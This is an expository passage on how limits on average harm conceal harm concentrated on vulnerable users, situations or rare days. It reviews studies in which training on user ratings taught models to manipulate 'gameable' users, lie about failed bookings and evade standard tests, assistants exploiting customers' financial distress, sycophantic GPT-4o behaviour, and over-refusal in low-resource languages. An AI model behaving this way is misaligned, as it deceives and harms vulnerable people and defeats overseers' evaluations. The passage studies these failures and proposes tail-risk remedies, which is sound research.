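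1. The current model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users' reactions are turned into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, makes well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely.
4. The updated model starts the next round, until the ratings stop improving.

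In the four settings, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, asked for a booking that failed without their seeing the error, wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions that revealed their views. At first, bad behaviour could win over every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the dangers of harmful choices and agree with extreme political opinions.

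Not everyone would thank a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two kinds. "Gameable" users give good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others do not. A language model wrote each user's background, which implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98 percent suitable advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages. It also persisted when the backgrounds no longer described gameable users as gullible, because the model could still tell the two kinds of user apart by other differences.

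The best policy deals separately with each kind of user it can recognise, just as it does when harm is penalised. Here, though, harm itself was not penalised, and only the disapproval of users who would object held the model back.

An average limit would not necessarily have prevented this. If everyone uses the system equally, a model can meet a 2 percent limit on harmful answers by giving them to the same 2 percent of users every time, which makes the Gini coefficient of individual risk 0.98. The vulnerable users in the two-group example at least gained something from the risk. The gameable users' ratings overstate what they gain, so training directs the harm to the people whose approval is the least reliable guide to their interests.

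### Tests and remedies that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues then ran public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original, and those trained with 2 percent gameable users showed no difference. These tests use general prompts, which lack the personal cues that bring out the behaviour. Testing on realistic users would help only if the sample were large enough. If 2 percent of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 would contain two of them on average, and 13 percent of such samples would contain none.

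The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total, but it improved the scores on the public tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead. In the therapy setting, the judge recognised harmful conversations well, but the model could still learn harmful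 behaviour from borderline ones that passed the filter.

The model's written reasoning was not a dependable warning either. In a version trained with 10 percent gameable users, the researchers let it reason privately before each answer. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and only rarely stated an openly harmful motive. (Written reasoning may not reflect how a model really reaches its answer, as the researchers acknowledge.)

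Language models simulated the users' messages and reactions. The 2 percent share of gameable users was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how common such people are. The trained models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and date from 2024. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show much. The experiment shows that ordinary optimisation can produce selective harm, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

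### Real ratings and newer models

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence that real users also reward conversations that may be bad for them. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. They used automated classifiers to detect "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or actions at odds with their values. The most common severe form, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. About one conversation in 300 had signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable.

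In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the central assumption of the experiment on gameable users, though imperfectly, because conversations in which users had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret got lower ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, on prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. It neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

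The Claude study could not measure whether harm was concentrated among a few users, because it examined each conversation in isolation. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, but they cannot tell how many people would be involved.

At least one team that runs a commercial chatbot has decided against training directly on thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) explains that users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts ratings learns to favour flattery. The team uses predicted ratings only as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers. This is a weaker use of the ratings than Williams and colleagues simulated, but it still gives some advantage to answers that please users.

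A model can also single out vulnerable people without having been trained on their ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a business goal hidden from the customer. In one case, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

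To separate this from ordinary salesmanship, the researchers paired each message that disclosed a vulnerability with one that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They counted how often the assistant used the disclosed situation as leverage, with and without the business goal. Targeting is the extra rise in that rate for the vulnerable customer:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customer) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, matched customer)

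For the nine open-source models together, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. Customers who said they understood little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge. Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers in distress or under financial strain.

The models differed widely. For Google's newest model in the test, Gemini-3.6-Flash, targeting reached 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly pursued the hidden goal, and GPT-5.4-mini used financial strain as leverage less than it did for the matched customers. Targeting is therefore avoidable in capable models. The study used invented conversations with a single reply and did not test whether real customers would follow the advice. The models had a goal but no limit on average harm.

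### Signs of suicide risk among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages indicated suicide risk. If ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, as Gizmodo assumed, the first estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

The smaller percentage does not mean the problem is smaller. A limit or a test that averages over messages gives these conversations a weight of 1 in 2,000, so even a large change in how the chatbot handles them would barely change the result. If the chatbot went from handling all of them well to handling half of them badly, the overall share of good answers would fall by only 0.025 percentage points.

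OpenAI also tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By an automated assessment, 91 percent of the answers complied with the company's guidelines, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9 percent by the 0.15 percent of users would not give a rate of harm. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. The 9 percent is also a share of answers, not of users. An answer that breaks the guidelines may do no harm, and clinicians who judged such answers agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

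OpenAI estimates that the update reduced non-compliant answers about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent in its normal traffic. It gave no starting rate, so the number that remain is unknown. It is also unclear from the weekly figures whether the same 1.2 million people return each week or different people are in crisis each time. If the same people were exposed repeatedly, that would be much closer to the few-users policy. OpenAI describes no average limit in this work, and the figures show only that a small share of users has the conversations in which a bad answer could be most dangerous.

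### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

An average over all users can also hide harm to teenagers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology, tested more than 4,000 prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the group published in October, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

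Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders and to take part in sexual or romantic role-play. It was worse at noticing when a teenager needed help from someone else. After the launch, it missed more than a quarter of the cases in which the testers thought it should have referred the user to a crisis service. It fell below the institute's 95 percent standard on three of the five most severe kinds of harm.

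Parental alerts were the most disputed part. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI rejected the findings. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company believes most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told Axios, where Fried's article appeared, that linking a parent's account can take several hours. The accounts that produced alerts were both older and more likely to have finished linking, so either difference could explain the published results. Repeating the test on new accounts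 after linking is complete would show which one does.

The linking delay has no obvious bearing on the missed crisis referrals. OpenAI's answer on the referrals was that its own larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the period. Both claims can be true, because the number of hotline messages can rise while ChatGPT still misses a quarter of the cases that need one. OpenAI's reply doesn't include the share of those cases that ChatGPT catches.

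The two sides also disagree about how age is judged. Test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13. OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals to judge age and may take up to two weeks, during which it applies weaker protections. A teenager who registers as an adult could therefore be more exposed than the safeguards for declared teenagers suggest.

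The institute receives funding from the technology industry, including OpenAI, but says it controls its own findings. Its testers chose the prompts, so the one-in-four figure is the failure rate on their test, not the proportion of teenagers harmed. The assessment is about gaps in protection for one group and involves no explicit limit on average harm.

### Differences by language and education

The group that gets less protection can be very large and still contribute little to an average. Hundreds of millions of people speak low-resource languages, meaning languages that are scarce in the text used to train models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2024 experiment by Deng and colleagues in which models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in these languages as in widely used ones, even when the user had no harmful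 aim.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a more recent but small test, in which Llama-3.1-8B received the same 75 safety-test prompts in six languages. None of the English answers was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers in the other five languages were (9.3 percent), with rates from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali. Software did both the translation and the labelling, so some of the answers counted as unsafe may be errors. Zero unsafe answers in 75 is also consistent with a true English rate of up to about 4 percent.

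If those rates held for a system that received 95 percent of its prompts in English, just under 0.5 percent of its answers would be unsafe overall. The system could meet a limit of 0.5 percent even if about one in eleven answers to prompts in other languages was unsafe. This limit is hypothetical, since the researchers tested a finished model without imposing one.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds 22 model configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. It uses a statistical model to separate a system's general robustness from the difficulty of each prompt, the difficulty of each language, and any extra weakness on a particular prompt in a particular language. It also finds weaknesses on specific topics in specific languages that overall scores do not show, so even a separate average for each language may be too coarse.

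Models can also treat users unequally by being too cautious with some of them. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages, which together have more than 1.2 billion speakers, and found that safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8 percent of prompts. Some models failed to flag unsafe answers, while others refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts. A count of unsafe answers would record these refusals as successes, although they make the system much less useful to the people affected.

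Evidence about education is older and concerns the quality of answers more than their safety. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models different descriptions of the user. The models' accuracy, truthfulness and refusals were worse for users with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. *Lost in Translation* (2026) finds a milder effect for people who write less fluent English. The answers they receive tend to match the weaker organisation and narrower vocabulary of their prompts, but not their grammatical mistakes. A poorly organised email does little harm, but an inaccurate answer about medication could do serious harm, and an estimate of harm that scores only whether a response looks unsafe might count neither.

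## When the harm falls in particular situations or on rare days

Harm can be uneven even when a system does not distinguish between people. The system may fail in one kind of situation, such as at a stopped school bus, so people who are often in that situation carry more risk than everyone else. Waymo's driverless taxis are a well-documented example. A single fault may also reach all users at the same time, causing a very bad day after many ordinary ones. An update that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how a fault can spread this way.

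### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas without a human at the wheel. Waymo finds that they had 82 percent fewer crashes in which anyone was injured than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
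|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The figures include injuries to people outside the taxi and count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which Waymo adjusts upwards because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

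This is the company's own analysis, but its results are consistent with those of an outside study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers would in every crash category in the table. The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, where Waymo still has about half as many.

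### The school-bus fault

Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, passing close to students who were getting off. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation that October.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The taxis' software already included features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. With the new predictions, a taxi waiting at a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off. Moving out of a bus's way is sensible almost everywhere,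 but here the software put it ahead of the duty to remain stopped.

The fault affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. Nothing in the filing suggests that Waymo trained the software under a limit on average harm. The case shows that software with a very good average can still have a weak spot, but not that an average limit created it.

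The illegal passes continued after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by late November, including one in which a taxi kept driving while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 by mid-January.

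At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

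On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry (RQ26006) into whether the update was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator's filing, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and dates most of them after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

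Neither statement settles whether the update worked. The faulty release was on the road for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the new inquiry came almost a year after that. Most incidents could therefore fall after the update even if it had greatly reduced their frequency. Waymo's reply offers limited reassurance because a taxi can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known case, on 22 September 2025.

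A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per stopped school bus encountered, before and after the update, compared with the same rate for human drivers on the same streets. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't include those figures.

### Why the crash average does not register it

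An injury rate per mile is the number of injury crashes divided by the miles driven. If a taxi illegally passes a stopped school bus and no child steps out, the taxi adds miles without adding a crash, so the pass very slightly lowers the rate. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own vehicle.

Actual injuries might not change the headline figure either. Suppose Waymo's fleet illegally passed 500 stopped buses and injured a child in one pass out of 100. Those five crashes would raise its total from about 182 to 187, and the overall reduction would still round to 82 percent. The reduction in the pedestrian row would fall from 93 to 87 percent, but that row does not separate children from adults.

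Breaking the average down by city would be misleading, because Austin, where the school district documented the most violations, has the lowest injury rate of Waymo's five areas, at 0.52 crashes per million miles. Waymo also combines results from all its software releases, which obscures the fault. At the roughly two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in October 2025, the nine weeks of the faulty release account for about 7 percent of the total distance.

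The people exposed are mainly children who ride school buses, since they get on or off one twice each school day. As bystanders, they gain nothing when the taxi saves a minute at the bus stop. They do benefit at other times from Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries, and they may well be safer overall than they would be with only human drivers on the road. The available figures cannot confirm this because they do not report children separately.

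All of this is evidence of exposure to danger, and there is no report that any child was hurt in these incidents. But an absence of injuries in a small number of cases is weak evidence of safety. If none of Austin's 24 illegal passes injured anyone, the true chance of injury per pass could still be as high as 12 percent. (In January 2026 a Waymo taxi did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a parked car and suffered minor injuries, as Waymo told NHTSA. No school bus was involved, and a crash of that kind does count in the injury rate.)

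### The GPT-4o update

Because Waymo's taxis share their software, a single release created the same flaw in Atlanta and Austin. The flaw could affect a taxi's driving only when it met a stopped bus. A change to a chatbot, by contrast, can affect every conversation as soon as the company releases it.

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was too sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company did not say how many people had encountered the behaviour, but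 ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users that year.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and user feedback. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, training on this kind of signal led models to manipulate gameable users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

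The company had tested the new version in several ways before the launch:

- Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users, with some tests on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
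- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style.

OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence comes from testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.

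The A/B test is the most instructive failure. A small random sample can easily miss a fault that affects 2 percent of users, but a fault in the model itself reaches the sample along with everyone else. OpenAI probably tested enough people, but it measured their approval, and people tend to approve of flattery, so the fault could register as an improvement. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy directly, the same test might have caught the problem while only a few users were exposed.

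### How a shared model links people's risks

When many people depend on one model, their risks are correlated, because a fault that harms one of them makes harm to the others more likely. Suppose that each of n users has the same probability p of harm on a given day, and that any two users' outcomes have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, their harms are independent. If it is 1, either both suffer harm or neither does. The variance of the daily number of harms is then

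n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In the running example, the variance is 0.999 when ρ = 0 (the even policy) and 999 when ρ = 1 (the rare-day policy). A correlation of only 0.01 raises the variance to about 11 without changing the expected harm.

If harms to different users are uncorrelated, having more users makes the daily total more predictable relative to its size. A million users, each with an independent 0.001 risk of harm per day, would suffer about 1,000 harms a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 32. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160, more than three times the average. Adding users does not remove this uncertainty, because they all depend on the same model. OpenAI made a similar point when it wrote that it had a responsibility to adjust with "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

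The GPT-4o update resembled the rare-day policy in that one cause reached everyone at once, after a period in which the average looked fine. But the rare-day policy harms every user on its bad day, whereas most people who received a flattering answer probably came to no harm. A closer model would be a fault that appears on one day in 100 and gives each of 1,000 users a 0.1 chance of harm that day. The expected total is still one harm a day and each person's overall risk is still 0.001, but about 100 people are harmed on a bad day. The variance of the daily total is about 100, which is between the variances of the even and rare-day policies.

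Even this version assumes that all users are equally at risk. Sycophancy is probably most dangerous for people who are already in crisis or considering something rash, so a fault that affects every user may still do most of its harm to a few of them.

The rare-day policy also does all its damage before anyone can respond. OpenAI's fault, by contrast, lasted several days, so detecting it quickly and having a working earlier version to restore reduced the harm. The update was not purely a matter of chance either, since OpenAI launched it after some of its own testers had expressed doubts.

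Finally, the rare-day policy has a known probability of 1 in 1,000, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for chatbot updates. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If the April update was one of them, one of the five went badly wrong, which is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. A developer would have almost no basis for estimating the probability of such events in an expected-harm calculation.

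### Whether a large average gain excuses a known weak spot

A defender of Waymo could say that its taxis prevent far more injuries than the school-bus fault is likely to cause, so they should keep driving while the fault is repaired. Waymo makes a related argument for early deployment. It cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

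The argument against a complete shutdown is strong. By Waymo's figures, its taxis have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At two million miles a week, taking them all off the road for the nine weeks of the faulty release would have led to about 56 more injury crashes, assuming human drivers covered the same distance. The fault led to 12 known citations and no collisions in that period.

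But in a letter of 20 November 2025, Austin's school district had asked Waymo only to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, until the company had made deeper changes to the software. The district put the rate of violations at 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Tanya Topka, who directed defect investigations at NHTSA, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

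The case for that refusal depends on how often an illegal pass would injure someone, and a rough calculation gives the threshold. Austin accounts for about 8 percent of Waymo's recorded miles, or about 155,000 of every two million. If the taxis drive equally at all hours, a pause of 20 hours a week would remove about 18,500 of those miles. If human drivers covered that distance at Austin's usual crash rate, there would be about one more injury crash every 20 weeks. The pause would prevent about 30 illegal passes in the same period, so it would prevent more injuries than it caused only if more than one in 30 of those passes would have injured someone. If the taxis are twice as busy in school hours, the threshold is one in 15.

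Those are high risks for a single pass, so Waymo's refusal could be right if we simply count injuries. But nobody has published an estimate of the actual risk, and Austin's 24 passes cannot rule out either threshold. A simple count also treats a child struck while leaving a bus the same as a driver with a sore neck. It also weighs a risk to schoolchildren against a benefit to road users in general, and the total alone cannot justify that trade.

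Waymo had options besides pausing at school hours or carrying on as before. When its taxis had trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, as it told NHTSA. It kept the rest of its service running and began returning to freeways on 25 June. For a fault on flooded roads, it gave all affected vehicles an interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). School buses are harder to avoid because they use ordinary streets. Still, a taxi could wait until a bus's lights stopped flashing, whatever a remote assistant said, though this would cause some delay. A large average gain is a poor reason to reject a restriction that would preserve nearly all of that gain.

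The defence also depends on the repair working. Waymo told the Austin district by letter on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place, and the district counted five more incidents by 20 November. Some of those may have involved taxis still waiting for the update, which took until 17 November to reach them all, but that cannot explain the January incident. The longer a repair takes, the less the situation resembles a temporary exception, and the same schoolchildren remain exposed throughout. If NHTSA's inquiry finds that illegal passes fell sharply after the update, Waymo's case for continuing will be much stronger than it looks from the incident count alone.

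The defence fails for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI had a better fallback. Replacing a Waymo taxi with an average human driver means more than five times as many injury crashes per mile, whereas replacing the new GPT-4o meant going back to the version people had been using the week before. OpenAI would have lost little by waiting, and its main evidence that the update was an improvement was the approval of users the model had been flattering.

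## Limits on the worst cases instead of the average

A developer who wants more than a good average can limit the worst outcomes directly. Finance and statistics have several methods for this, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models. All of them focus on the tail of a distribution, meaning the most harmful few percent of outcomes. The methods measure the tail differently, but it matters even more whether harm is counted per answer, per day or per person.

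### Ways to limit the tail

Suppose two chatbots have the same average harm score. The first one's answers all score 1. The second one's answers score 0 nine times in ten and 10 the rest of the time.

A chance limit caps the probability that the cost C exceeds some threshold c:

P(C > c) ≤ ε

With a threshold of 5 and an ε of 0.05, the first chatbot passes and the second fails. A chance limit suits cases with a clear line between success and failure, but it ignores how far an outcome goes beyond that line. If the harm from each of the second chatbot's bad answers were 1,000 instead of 10, the probability of crossing the threshold would still be 0.1. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to limits on a single quantile of harm (the value at risk), which work in much the same way.

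Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the harm into account. It is the average cost within the worst stated fraction of cases. For the worst 20 percent, it is 1 for the first chatbot and 5 for the second, because half of the second one's worst fifth costs 10 and the other half costs 0. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed training algorithms for both chance limits and CVaR limits on a system's accumulated cost. For the worst fraction α, a convenient formula is

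CVaR = the lowest value, over all η, of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α

The number η is a trial threshold, and the formula reaches its lowest value when η is set where the tail begins. For the second chatbot, this is η = 0, which gives 0 + (0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 5. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula because training can adjust the threshold together with the model.

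The maximum in the formula resembles RePO's rectified cost, with the cut-off at the edge of the tail instead of at zero. Making answers below that edge even safer does not lower the CVaR, so a CVaR limit reduces safety compensation but does not eliminate it. If only 1 percent of answers are unsafe, the worst 5 percent are mostly safe ones, and their negative costs can still offset the unsafe answers.

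Spectral risk measures generalise this idea by giving every quantile its own weight:

risk = ∫ w(q) Q(q) dq

Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of outcomes do not exceed. The weights w(q) add up to one and never fall as outcomes get worse. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and weights of zero outside the tail give CVaR. With w(q) = 2q, the second chatbot's risk is 10 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.9, while the first chatbot's is still 1.

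First-order stochastic dominance requires no choice of weights. A new policy dominates a reference policy on safety if its cost is at least as low at every quantile:

Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q

Neither chatbot dominates the other, because the second does less harm over most of the range of outcomes but more at the worst end. A third chatbot whose bad answers did 8 units of harm instead of 10 would dominate the second. Dominance is a demanding standard because it implies that the new policy does at least as well on every spectral measure, so it leaves many pairs of policies unranked.

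The remaining option is to apply the limit separately in every state:

E[C | state s] ≤ d for every s

In the earlier example of twenty equally common scenarios, a 5 percent cap in each one would rule out a policy that always breaks the rules in the hardest scenario. Such a cap still averages over random outcomes within each scenario. A stricter version requires the harm from every outcome to stay within the budget with probability one. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to meet this standard by tracking the remaining budget as a model writes. The guarantee covers the optimal policy, but the practical version searches only a limited number of continuations. In tests, 91.04 percent of answers from Alpaca-7B stayed within the budget, as did all answers from Beaver-7B, which had already been through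 safety training.

### High confidence about the average

A guarantee can sound like protection against the worst cases when it covers only the average. A developer estimates average harm from a finite sample, so a model may appear to meet its limit when it does not. HC-RLHF, short for High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback, protects against this error. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts for a final test and train the model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. On the prompts set aside, they then compute

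upper bound = average cost in the test + t × standard deviation / √m

where m is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. If not, it returns "No Solution Found". With a confidence setting of 90 percent, the chance of returning a model whose true average is over the limit is at most 10 percent.

In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded its limit. This result agrees with the theory but is not a very strong test of it, because it is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10 percent. In single runs with Llama-3.2-3B, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met average cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12.

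None of this prevents harm from concentrating on a few users or days. As the test grows, the upper bound approaches the true average, which is 0.001 harms per user per day under all three policies (even, few-users and rare-day). The penalty on the standard deviation does discourage wide variation in how harmful answers are during training, but unusually safe answers increase the penalty too.

The guarantee also assumes that test cases are independent and drawn from the same distribution as later use. Under the rare-day policy, 4,000 conversations from a single day are effectively one observation. On 999 days out of 1,000, they would contain no harm, and the upper bound would be zero.

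### How RAD compares two models

RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance) targets the distribution of costs itself. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's costs with those of a reference model, which in their experiments is the model before safety training. They replace the limit on average cost with this constraint:

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

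The left side compares the models' costs rank by rank, with each model's costs sorted from lowest to highest. Each rank contributes the amount by which the new model's cost is lower, or zero if it isn't lower. The average of these contributions must be at least κ.

Training requires knowing how a small change in the model would affect this quantity. The researchers calculate this using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. If moving a unit of probability from a new cost x to a reference cost y carries a penalty of max(y − x, 0), the smallest possible total equals the left side of the constraint. The plan that achieves this total can change abruptly when costs shift slightly, so they add a term that favours spread-out plans. This makes the problem smooth, and Sinkhorn iteration solves it quickly by repeatedly rescaling the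 plan.

The solution shows how much each cost quantile contributes. During training, an answer receives its usual reward plus a bonus for every contributing quantile that its cost does not exceed. A multiplier, adjusted as training goes on, sets the size of the bonus.

A developer can also weight the quantiles of harm. A weight of zero up to the 90th percentile and 10 above it counts only the most harmful tenth of answers, which corresponds to CVaR for that tenth. Other weights correspond to other spectral measures.

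### A gap in RAD's constraint

The constraint as written allows a worse tail, because it sums over only the quantiles where the new model is less harmful and ignores those where it is more harmful.

Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 0 and κ is 10, the value used in the experiments. The new model's answers have a cost of −11 in 95 percent of cases and 50 in the other 5 percent. The left side is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which exceeds κ, so the new model passes even though the average cost of its worst 5 percent of answers has risen from 0 to 50. Its average cost over all answers is −7.95, so it would fail a limit of −10 on the average cost.

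With equal weights, RAD's constraint is looser than an average limit of the same size. The fall in average cost equals the gaps where the new model's cost is lower minus the gaps where it is higher. Any model whose average cost falls by κ therefore satisfies the constraint, but some models that satisfy it have a smaller fall, or none.

CVaR weights only partly close the gap. Suppose every answer in the reference model's worst tenth has a cost of 20. In the new model, nine tenths of that tail has a cost of 0, and the rest, 1 percent of all answers, has a cost of 300. The weighted constraint evaluates to 0.9 × 20 = 18 and is satisfied, but CVaR has risen from 20 to 30.

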